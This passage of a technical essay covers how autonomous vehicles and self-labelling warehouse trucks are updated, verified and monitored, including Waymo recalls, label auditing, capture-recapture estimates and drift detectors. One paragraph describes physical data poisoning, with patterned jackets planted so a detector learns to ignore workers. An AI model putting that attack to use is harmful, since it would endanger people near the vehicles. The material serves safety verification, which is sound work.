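Certification has been slow, even though PilotEye is a fixed algorithm that advises a pilot, which is about the easiest case a regulator could get. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company hoped for approval by early 2025. By June 2025 the American and European regulators had completed two of their four audits, and AIN (2025) reported that approval was expected at the end of that year. In October the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

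### The school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's taxis stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The release changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. The fault came from combining that feature with the new predictions. The software could then treat a taxi waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking the bus, so the taxi moved off. Waymo's review covers road rules, but the release passed it, and the validation layer did not stop the taxis either. School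 holidays may have made the fault harder to spot, because few school buses run in the weeks before an August release.

Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the affected vehicles in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

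On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. This account is from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators. The software had detected its own uncertainty, but the person gave the wrong answer, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a correct decision.

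In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. The regulator has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

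The safety engineer Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a problem is solved. He roughly estimates that Waymo's taxis break the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo maintains that its taxis did better than humans from the start. "Failed" may be too strong for the January case, because the taxi's mistake came from the remote worker and not from the behaviour the update was meant to correct, although the risk to a passing child is the same either way.

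### How a company takes a version back

In the school-bus case, Waymo repaired the new release instead of going back to an earlier version. One likely reason is that a release contains many changes, so going back would also have undone the useful ones.

In another case, restoring an earlier software version would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The affected software dates back to March 2022, so Waymo had no recent unaffected version to restore.

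Waymo instead restricted its taxis' freeway driving, first in April 2026, after six cases in Phoenix in which taxis drove past signs for closed ramps. It lifted the restrictions after improving how the taxis responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, a way into construction zones that the April measures had missed. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

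Shrinking the operating domain is a blunt remedy, but it works before anyone knows the cause of a problem. If a new detector fails at the loading doors, the company can keep all 200 warehouse trucks away from the doors that same day, even if it has no usable older version of the detector. The restriction only helps if somebody notices the failure.

### Prototypes and products side by side

| | Research prototypes | Waymo taxis | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | PilotEye |
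|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Settings, instructions or model weights | Driving software; maps and operating limits separately | Driving software | Detection algorithm |
| How often | After each round of trials | Regular releases, with urgent fixes between them; maps continuously | With each software update | Periodic updates |
| Acceptance test | Usually a score comparison; some keep every change | Twelve criteria weighed together | Tesla's own tests in the US; official approval first in Europe | Separate dataset, then aviation certification |
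| Human role | Writes the test in advance | Reviews and approves each release; remote staff answer questions | Company approves; driver supervises | Engineers train and lock it; pilot acts on warnings |
| Rollback | Keep or restore an earlier version | Restrict or suspend service, then repair | Recall or measures imposed by the regulator | Load a new version |
| Evidence on rare failures | Too few trials | Over 200 million driverless miles, across many versions | Billions of miles, but with a driver correcting errors | Verification dataset |

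The shipped products have far better evidence about rare failures than the prototypes do, but that evidence covers whole fleets over years and seldom the version about to be released.

### Evidence or caution?

Companies still keep people in the improvement loop, although prototypes can already run all of it without them. Perhaps nobody can yet produce evidence good enough to do without those people. Or perhaps the evidence would be good enough, and companies hold back because they fear lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity.

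Tesla's documents somewhat support the second explanation. The company classifies its software as driver assistance and stresses that this label reflects who is responsible, not what the technology can do. It can thus sell a very capable system while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Waymo has no driver to rely on, owns every car it recalled, and involves its legal division in the release process. Gouverneur also mentioned no technical obstacle when answering about customers' recordings.

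But Tesla's example suggests that liability isn't the main barrier to letting cars learn by themselves. Tesla's drivers carry the responsibility, and American law lets the company update its cars without prior approval, yet it still trains centrally. The amount of computation required helps explain where training happens, but a company could still train in a data centre and have a program release the result every night.

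The lack of a number for total risk stands in the way of that program. An automatic acceptance test needs a rule that turns evidence into a yes or no, but Favarò and colleagues, who have more driverless experience than almost anyone, say that the risks cannot yet be added up. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI, and Axios notes that Waymo's head start is an advantage in a long and expensive race. The recall reports are more persuasive, since no company gains by filing them.

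So missing evidence looks like the larger obstacle. It also makes the legal obstacle worse, because a company that could reliably predict how its next version would behave would have less to fear from a court. In the school-bus query, the regulator is asking about one known behaviour in fewer than 3,000 cars, with a year of driving since the fix, and the question is still unresolved. An automatic acceptance test would have to settle the same question for every behaviour that matters before the update went out.

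## How can data the agent collected itself be verified?

A developer can check the labels an agent writes for itself against a second sensor, physical constraints such as motion, or human judgement of a random sample. The developer can also record where each label came from and compare the agent's output with reference data that someone else has labelled. All of these checks catch some errors, but it is hard to catch errors that the camera, the radar and the labelling model share.

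### How a missed person becomes "background"

Suppose the crouching worker from earlier is beside a pallet when one of the warehouse trucks passes the end of the aisle. The detector gives the worker a confidence score of 0.2, and the truck ignores anything below 0.5. The truck still saves the clip because a second worker is standing in plain view further down. That night the labelling software, which runs the same detector, draws a box around the standing worker but not the crouching one.

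The missing box has the same effect as labelling the crouching worker "background". Ordinary detector training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background and penalises the model for any score it gives to an object there. The worker's old score of 0.2 was already too low, and training now pushes it towards zero. This less sensitive model then produces the following week's labels.

If the same box is missing from a held-out clip, the acceptance test counts a correct detection of the worker as a false alarm and does not penalise a miss, so it favours the more dangerous candidate.

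### Four other faults in the recordings

A wrong pseudo-label leaves a recording that somebody could check, but selection bias may leave none. Trucks can't store everything, so they save a clip when something triggers the recorder, such as a detected person or hard braking. If the crouching worker had been alone in the aisle, the truck would not have saved a clip.

Filters can also leave gaps in the training data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector design with a stage that may reject camera images for low light or heavy noise. This makes sense while the vehicle is driving, because a rejected image can trigger a safe state. But if the rejected images are also left out of the training store, the next version can't learn from them how to detect signs in the dark.

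Sensors also lose calibration, and their measurements then no longer match the world or each other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that such a fault shifts the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. If a knock turns a truck's radar by one degree, a person 30 metres away appears about half a metre to one side. Software that combines the radar's measurements with the camera's images will then draw boxes beside people instead of around them.

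The agent's behaviour affects what data it collects. A route planner that avoids delays may steer the trucks away from aisles where they often stop for people, so those aisles appear less often in the data. A developer can correct for this by giving recordings from those aisles more weight, as long as the trucks still visit them sometimes. If the trucks used to take an aisle on every trip and now take it on one in ten, each recording from there can count ten times. Weighting cannot correct for aisles the trucks never visit.

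Finally, someone may plant misleading examples, an attack known as data poisoning. An intruder could alter files in the training store, but a fleet that collects its own data can also be poisoned by someone without access to its computers. For example, someone could hang jackets with a distinctive pattern on pallets for several weeks. The trucks would correctly label the jackets as background, and a later version might learn that the pattern means nobody is there, which would endanger a worker wearing one. Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because they are all correct.

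### Counting the people whom both sensors missed

A developer can compare the labels with data from a second sensor and, under the right conditions, estimate how many people both sensors missed. The estimation method comes from ecology. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes how researchers catch, tag and release animals, then catch animals again and use the overlap between the two catches to estimate the whole population.

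Say the camera finds n1 people, the radar finds n2, and m people appear in both counts. If the two sensors miss people independently, the radar finds the same share of all N people as it does of those the camera found:

n2 / N = m / n1, so N = n1·n2 / m

If the camera finds 9,800 people and the radar finds 9,000, including 8,900 the camera also found, together they find 9,800 + 9,000 − 8,900 = 9,900 people. The formula gives an estimated total of 9,800 × 9,000 / 8,900, or about 9,910, so about ten people were missed by both sensors.

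*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the simple formula to deaths in the Gaza conflict. It lists four conditions for the simple formula: the population must not change between the two counts, every individual must be equally easy to find, the counts must be independent, and nobody may mistake one individual for another. Two sensors that watch the same aisle at the same moment meet the first condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the other three.

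Shared blind spots cause the worst errors. Suppose another 50 people crouch where neither sensor can detect them. The three counts don't change, so the formula still gives 9,910, but the true number is about 9,960. The sensors have missed about 60 people instead of ten.

The blind spot need not be total. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of people that the camera and the radar find, and let both find a share p1·p2 + c, where c measures how far they succeed and fail together. Then:

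estimate = N × p1·p2 / (p1·p2 + c)

Whenever c is positive, the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that positive dependence is common even between two lists of patients or residents. We should expect it between two sensors as well, since distance and obstacles make a person harder for both to detect. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which applies similar reasoning to two researchers searching for papers, ends by cautioning against treating every item as equally easy to find.

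On real sensor data, the formula can greatly underestimate how many objects both detectors missed. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the nuScenes street scenes and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians, the camera alone found 13.7%, the lidar alone found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. A developer who had only the first three figures would use the formula to estimate that both detectors missed about 10% of the pedestrians. That estimate leaves out almost three-quarters of the pedestrians that both missed.

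A common remedy is to apply the formula separately to groups of objects that are about equally easy to find. Cao and colleagues' figures for all types of object can be used to try this, with the objects grouped by distance.

| Distance from the car | Both missed, by the formula | Both missed, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 6.9% | 35.2% |
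| Over 50 m | 3.7% | 58.3% |

Sorting by distance doesn't fix the estimate. Joint misses are most common beyond 50 metres, but the estimate predicts fewer of them there than at middle range.

These miss rates probably overstate how many people went entirely unnoticed. Cao and colleagues count a detection only if its box overlaps the true one enough, so a box about 40 centimetres away from a pedestrian's true position can count as a miss. The warehouse trucks also use radar rather than lidar, so their miss rates would differ. But it would be rash to assume that their sensors fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that neural networks may fail together even when they work from different data, though it did not test sensors as different as cameras and radars.

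Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the software fails to pair 1% of the 8,900 double detections, m falls to 8,811 and the estimate rises to about 10,010. This adds about 100 people who do not exist, when the search is for about ten. False detections also distort the counts. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), which compares solar panels detected by remote sensing with official registries, measures the detector's error rates on a validated sample, uses them to correct the raw count, and reports an interval for the result.

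So the two-sensor estimate is better for detecting problems than for ruling them out. A high figure means something is wrong with the sensors or the matching, but a low figure may only mean that the sensors fail together.

### Motion and other physical constraints

When two sensors disagree, physical limits can sometimes show which one is wrong. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) gives each detected object a score that falls as its size or speed exceeds a set maximum. If the limit for a person is 10 metres per second and a "person" appears to move at 20, the excess equals the limit and the score drops from 1 to e⁻¹, or 0.37. The method also counts a miss against a sensor only if the object was in that sensor's unobstructed view, so a camera isn't penalized for missing an object behind a shelf. Checks like these can remove impossible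 objects, but they can't add an object that both sensors missed.

Motion can add some of those boxes. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an image model on videos that have no human labels. They start from optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. Neighbouring pixels that move together probably belong to one object, so a program groups them. It also discards frames where the flow is unreliable and treats the largest group as background. This produced 195 million labelled frames from 7,163 hours of video.

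The next stage, motion-verified self-training, uses the same videos again. The trained model proposes outlines of further objects, which are checked against the motion in the videos. To be kept, an outline must have at least 40% of its border on edges in the flow, where the speed of the pixels changes sharply, and no more than 5% of its interior on such edges. The number of labelled frames rose to 421 million.

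The extra labels modestly improved distance estimation in a controlled test, but this gain does not concern finding people. On a standard scale, the error was 6.97 before further training, 6.99 after more training on the old labels, and 6.88 after slightly less training on the new ones.

Li and colleagues also compared the labels with outlines from SAM 2, a general-purpose model that plays no part in their training. On 200 frames that had labels from both stages, the average number of labelled objects per frame rose from 1.6 to 2.4, while the overlap between matching outlines fell slightly, from 83.8% to 81.6%. But the new labels covered just 16.6% of the area SAM 2 marked as objects, up from 13.8%. Labels derived from motion seem to be fairly accurate but to cover only a minority of what is in the picture.

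The training method compares pairs of pixels. To allow for these gaps, it skips any pair in which both pixels are in the background, because the background may contain unlabelled objects. It therefore never teaches the model that an unlabelled person looks like the floor, as happened with the crouching worker. But the result is a general image model, and a detector built on it would still need labels for people.

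Li and colleagues acknowledge that objects seldom receive a label if they are small, heavily hidden or moving like their surroundings. The crouching worker could be all three. From a moving truck, near things shift across the image faster than distant ones, so even a motionless person stands out against a far wall. But a person pressed against a pallet is at the same distance and shifts with it, so the flow shows no edge between them. The flow also comes from the same camera as the picture, so a fogged lens would spoil both.

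### Auditing a random sample

People can find errors that no automatic check would flag, but they can't look at everything. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. An audit that finds no errors in 3,000 random samples therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For n samples with no errors, the bound is about 3/n.

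The bound applies only to the population that was sampled. If the trucks save clips only when they detect somebody, even a perfect audit of those clips gives no information about the people the detector missed. Recording at random times as well, whether or not the detector finds anyone, solves this problem. At 100,000 encounters a day, recording a random 1% of working time would capture about 1,000 encounters, so three days would be enough for an audit of 3,000 encounters.

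Those 3,000 samples should also come from separate encounters, because thirty video frames of one worker in one aisle will probably all be right or all be wrong. If they were frames from only 100 encounters, the bound would be closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

A low average error rate can hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose that one encounter in 2,000 involves a crouching worker and that the fleet mislabels every one of them. The overall error rate is 0.05%, and a random audit of 3,000 encounters has about a one in five chance of missing every case. The same number of scattered errors might do little harm, but these all teach the model the same mistake. Random audits can also miss deliberate tampering. If an attacker plants 30 clips among a week's 700,000 encounters, a sample of 3,000 has only about a one in eight chance of including any. Auditors can improve their odds by also examining suspicious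 groups, such as clips where the sensors disagree, as long as they keep the random sample separate for estimating the overall error rate.

Random sampling also corrects the two-sensor estimate. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods* explains that a second count is independent by design if it comes from a random sample of the population. Suppose auditors label everyone they can see in randomly chosen recordings and find 1,000 people, of whom the two sensors had found 985. The sensors detected 9,900 people in all, so the estimated total is 9,900 / 0.985, or about 10,050. By this estimate, both sensors missed about 150 people, compared with ten under the simple formula.

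This works only if the auditors can see the people they are counting. An auditor who randomly misses one in five wrong labels raises the bound only from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if a worker is invisible in the recording, every auditor will approve the "empty" label.

Human labels are also less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with people from companies and research organisations that work on automated driving. Interviewees were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and they warned that annotators differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only visible parts. Agreement on rare cases is hard to measure because they have no definitive ground truth. Where teams had halved manual review to save money, wrong class labels remained in the unchecked data. These are practitioners'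 accounts, not measured error rates, but they suggest that an auditor and a labelling model could both repeat a mistake in the written instructions.

### Could a program decide which labels to trust?

Auditing measures how many labels are wrong. A developer would also like to use a small set of human labels to choose which pseudo-labels are safe to train on. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, do this for text. Their "judge" is a small language model that reads the transcript of an AI agent's attempt at a task, such as a booking on a website, and scores how likely the attempt is to have succeeded. Their method, CERTHARVEST, adds to the judge's training data as follows:

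1. People label attempts at a set of calibration tasks, and the developer puts half of these tasks aside.
2. On the other half, a program looks for the highest score threshold at which, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the attempts below it were really successes.
3. Every unlabelled attempt that scores below the threshold gets the pseudo-label "failure".
4. The judge trains on these labels as well, and the developer tests it on the tasks put aside and on further test tasks. No pseudo-label ever enters either set.

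The program calculates the confidence by resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts, because attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. On one dataset, a method that treated attempts as independent approved automatic decisions for 98% of them. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the method's error rate exceeded the 20% error budget used there in 17.5% of the resamples, although its guarantee allowed at most 5%.

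Gan and colleagues ran six harvests on three datasets and compared the pseudo-labels with the withheld true outcomes. In each harvest, between 0% and 4.1% of the labels were wrong, well within the 10% error budget. For tool-using agents, the share of attempts that the judge could safely reject without a human rose from 29.3% to 34.7% over two rounds. When a judge from other fields was too weak to be certified, the method harvested nothing, as it should.

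On transcripts from live websites, however, a second round cut the judge's certified share from 58.5% to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of the new labels were wrong. The budget limits how many labels are wrong, but not how lopsided the collection is. This collection contained only failures that the judge already recognised easily, and the second round exaggerated that bias. A fleet that keeps only the clips it labels "empty aisle" with the most confidence would run the same risk.

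The result may not carry over to sensor data, for several reasons. One is that the method only works when the record contains evidence of success or failure, as a transcript usually does. In one set of code repairs, the outcome depended on hidden tests that never appeared in the transcript, and no judge earned a certificate. Sensor data would lack the evidence in the same way if a worker were hidden from both sensors.

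The calibration and unlabelled tasks also came from a random split of the same collections. But a fleet's new recordings come from wherever its trucks go next, which may be a cold store that no calibration clip covers.

An error budget of 10% is also far too loose. If 10% of 100,000 "empty aisle" clips contained people, the next version would train on 10,000 clips with missed workers. Even the best harvest, with no errors among 296 labels, only shows that the error rate is below about 1%. But a sensor developer could safely borrow the practices of keeping human labels that the loop never touches and resampling by encounter or by warehouse instead of by frame.

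### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets a standard for such discipline for AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. It doesn't cover warehouse trucks, but its approach to data would suit them.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the standard treats a dataset much like a safety-critical component. The developer derives data requirements from the system's safety requirements and its operational design domain, then designs and builds the dataset. At each stage, engineers look for gaps that could cause harm, such as missing examples of pedestrians at night. Verification, validation and maintenance follow, as they do for the system itself.

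The standard names nine properties that a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Self-collected data can fall short on several of them. Completeness means covering the whole operating domain, but the trucks record only what they detect. Independence means information must not leak between training and test data. Splitting neighbouring frames of one video between the two sets breaks that rule, and so does taking both sets from the same streets. A fleet that drives the same aisles every week would therefore have to reserve whole warehouses for testing.

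A dataset can meet its written requirements and still lack important cases. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 fully annotated images. A set of 11,000 fails if only 9,500 are annotated, but 10,000 fully annotated images would pass even if none showed a crouching worker. Another of their examples accepts pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden. A developer could follow that rule and still have no images of someone mostly hidden behind a pallet. Validation should reveal such gaps, but only if someone thinks to test for them. For a fleet that retrains every week, someone would have to think of every such case each week.

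Traceability requires provenance records. For the trucks, each label should list the sensor, the date of its last calibration, what triggered the recording, the software version that was driving and the model that produced the label. If a mechanic then finds that truck 17's radar is out of line, the developer can withdraw every label the radar has influenced since its last good calibration. Digital signatures added at the sensor would also expose files that were changed later. But provenance shows only where a label came from, so even the missing box around the crouching worker and the mislabeled jackets on the pallets would have flawless records.

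### Why internal agreement is not enough

Scientists who analyse satellite images face the same problem, and they can't check the site in person. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures a flooded area from images taken before and after the flood. The agent picks the wrong dates, overlays maps that use different coordinate systems and converts units incorrectly. No step produces an error message, and the final figure looks plausible.

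Munir and colleagues are particularly worried about agents that improve by rating their own work, for instance by checking whether several lines of reasoning agree or by using a learned critic. These signals measure coherence, but a flood map is right only if it matches the water on the ground. The researchers argue that such agents can settle on strategies that are stable but wrong, and that improvement needs outside validation.

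This position paper has no experiment of its own, but the driving data support its argument. In Cao and colleagues' test, neither the camera nor the lidar produced a valid detection for 37.1% of the pedestrians, so the two sensors agreed. If agreement had been the standard for verification, all of those people would have entered the training set as background.

Internal checks are still worth running because they take few resources and can cover every recording. A disagreement is a reliable sign that something needs attention, but agreement is weak evidence that the data are correct, especially when the two sides have had the same training, view or instructions.

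For the trucks, outside validation means reference data whose labels do not depend on the trucks' cameras or radars. The company could ask staff to wear location tags for a week, or place dummies in crouching positions at measured spots behind pallets. Hawkins's traffic-sign example shows why the spots must be measured. One of its requirements is to place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, which nobody can check without an independent survey. This reference data would reveal the shared blind spot that the two-sensor formula cannot detect. Dummies would also recreate the close encounters that a cautious fleet no longer has.

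Reference data have limits too, because visitors wear no tags and dummies take only the poses that an engineer thought of. Layouts and clothing change, so the reference set goes out of date, and the company needs a drift alarm to know when to renew it. The set also has to stay out of the improvement loop, because a pipeline that can read the reference labels may eventually train on them. A separate team should therefore hold the data and return only the results.

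## How can falling performance be detected when conditions change?

A developer can detect falling performance directly, by checking a sample of the system's answers against the truth, or indirectly, by monitoring its inputs or confidence. Direct checks are reliable, but they are slow when failures are rare. Indirect signals can arrive within minutes, but each kind misses some changes, and many of the changes it detects are harmless.

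### Five kinds of drift

Let x be what a truck's sensors measure and y the truth, here whether a person is in its path. Then p(x) describes how often each measurement occurs, p(y) how common people are, and p(y|x) how likely a person is, given the measurement. The joint probability splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Any of these parts can change:

- The inputs. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. When the cold store opens, more images show hooded coats. Somebody in a hooded coat is still a person, but the detector saw few of them in training.
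- How common things are. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Before Christmas the company hires temporary staff, and people become five times as common in the aisles.
- What measurements mean. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. A low, slow radar echo used to come from an empty trolley. Then stock-takers start using wheeled stools, and the same echo often comes from a seated person.
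- The sensors. Dirt, scratches and electronic noise change p(x|y), the measurements that a given scene produces. An ageing radar may record a person as faintly as it once recorded a cardboard box.
- The agent's own updates. A version that brakes earlier or takes other routes changes p(x) even if nothing in the warehouse has changed. An update can also shift the scale of the confidence scores, so that old alarm thresholds no longer fit.

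These kinds of change overlap. Suppose a blurred shape is 20 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when nobody is. If people are present in 1% of views, the shape has about a 17% chance of being a person, but if staffing increases and people are present in 5% of views, the chance rises to 51%. A detector tuned to the old staffing would still score the shape at 0.17, so the truck would not stop.

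Some common measures don't detect this error. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a medical risk model over 12 months as the predicted outcome gradually changes in frequency. A score for how well the model ranks patients stayed at about 0.83, while the average gap between predicted and true probabilities rose from 0.02 to 0.12. This is a toy example, but it is relevant to a truck that brakes at a fixed confidence level, because the truck depends on the probabilities and not just the ranking.

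### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitor needs no labels. Engineers keep a reference set of data from the time of approval and choose features to track, such as image brightness or the number of radar echoes. Each day the monitor compares the new values with the reference values and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves.

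This approach assumes that harmful changes show up in the chosen features. It would quickly detect a fogged lens, but not the wheeled stools, because the radar echoes look the same as before. It could also miss a new coat that appears in one image in 10,000. Brighter lamps might set it off without affecting safety.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five such monitors for 30 simulated days on census income data that did not drift, so every alarm was false. The Population Stability Index, a histogram comparison popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it received 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days when it received 200. Maximum Mean Discrepancy raised almost no false alarms but also detected almost none of the changes that Singh later introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the best balance between avoiding false alarms and detecting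 drift, with alarms on up to 90% of the days with drift.

A trial on hospital images shows how hard it is to evaluate such a monitor without known faults. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) monitored two commercial AI products on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts in Britain. One part of the monitor flagged unusual images. Another tracked whether each product reported a finding more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex. Luis and colleagues set the alarm limits using 5,000 simulated runs per finding, with a false-alarm probability of about 5%.

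The monitor flagged few images, mostly for poor quality, and detected few changes in the products' outputs. But nobody had introduced a known fault, so the trial could not measure how long detection takes, and the lack of detected changes could mean either that the products were stable or that the monitor was insensitive. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the platform. At one site, clinicians accepted the AI's answers more often over the weeks, possibly because they had come to rely on it. A monitor that used their agreement as a measure of accuracy would have recorded this as an improvement.

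### Tests that stay valid every day

False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 18 false alarms a year, and separate daily tests on 200 trucks at 1% raise two a day. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the data are checked.

One family, conformal test martingales, works like a series of bets. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the steps:

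1. Give each new observation a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the truth.
2. Compare it with earlier scores. The p-value is roughly the share of scores that are at least as strange, and if nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Start with a stake of 1. After each observation, multiply the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and has to be chosen before p is known.
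4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches a limit c.

With ε = −1, a strange observation with p = 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life, and fourteen observations in a row at p = 0.1 would trigger it.

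The guarantee assumes that the order of observations carries no information while nothing is wrong. Warehouse data break that assumption every evening when daylight fades. The basic test also reacts to harmless changes, so Prinster and colleagues reweight the old data to resemble the new inputs and run a second test on the inputs alone. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, the meaning of the measurements has probably changed, which an input test alone would miss.

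Prinster and colleagues introduced such a change into data from a US survey of medical spending and repeated the experiment 200 times. Their test needed about 116 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 537 for an older method that tracks errors directly. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms. But both needed the true answer for every observation, which the trucks have only for audited encounters.

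*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how observations made after a fault can enter the reference data that define "normal". The fault then looks ordinary, and the evidence for it weakens. A fixed reference set prevents this but requires an allowance for its limited size.

### Tracking the error rate itself

A second family of sequential tests follows the average error since deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when

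L(t) > U + ε

U is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, ε is the tolerated increase, and L(t) is a lower bound on the average error rate up to time t. L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. The method makes no assumption about the type of drift, but it needs correctly labelled samples that represent current operation. It can't identify the cause of a rise, and it doesn't detect changes that leave the average error rate the same.

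Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels required. Another model labels the unlabelled data, and a small set of true labels corrects its bias. In simplified form:

estimated error = E(unlabelled, pseudo) + [E(labelled, true) − E(labelled, pseudo)]

Each E is an average error, computed with the data and labels given in brackets. A poor labelling model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

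Zhang and colleagues tested this by gradually adding noise to the images a classifier received. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average error passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor raised its alarm at about step 760. A method using only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 800, and a method using no labels raised none during the test. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor.

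The same approach also shortened the delay in a simulated radio receiver as the direction of a user's signal drifted from the assumed one. True labels are easy to get in radio because a transmitter can send symbols agreed in advance. The closest equivalent for the trucks is a dummy at a measured spot.

### Estimating errors without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do without labels in service by using the model's own uncertainty. For a classifier that is simply right or wrong, their bound amounts to:

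error rate now ≥ share uncertain now − share uncertain but right before deployment

If 5% of answers were uncertain but correct before deployment and 30% are uncertain now, at least 25% of answers should now be wrong. This holds only if the share of answers that are uncertain but correct has risen by no more than the current share of confident mistakes. Checking that assumption requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid using.

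The assumption held in most of Schirmer and colleagues' tests. With the permitted false-alarm probability set at 20%, the monitor detected heavy image noise within 25 steps. It raised no alarm on clean images or on satellite photographs from later years, where the error rose but remained acceptable. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, though, this method was the one that raised no alarm.

The trucks' most dangerous mistakes are the confident ones. If the detector is 98% sure that an aisle is empty when a worker is crouching in it, the mistake doesn't increase the share of uncertain answers, so the bound can stay at zero even while the trucks miss people.

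### How long would an alarm take?

Suppose a fault raises the trucks' miss rate from one in a million to one in 10,000. With 100,000 encounters a day, the fleet misses about ten people a day. Auditors who check a random 1% of encounters find a miss about every ten days, by which time the trucks have missed about 100 people. The auditors have a 5% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days. With a 1% audit, the expected number of misses before the first discovery is about 100, however bad the fault is.

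Finding a single miss doesn't prove that anything has changed, because even at the permitted rate, the auditors have about a 31% chance of finding at least one in a year. If the company waits until they find two misses within 30 days, a false alarm occurs in only about 1% of years, but detecting the fault takes about 20 days on average.

General-purpose methods can take much longer. For the version that uses only true labels, Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate delay:

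delay ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

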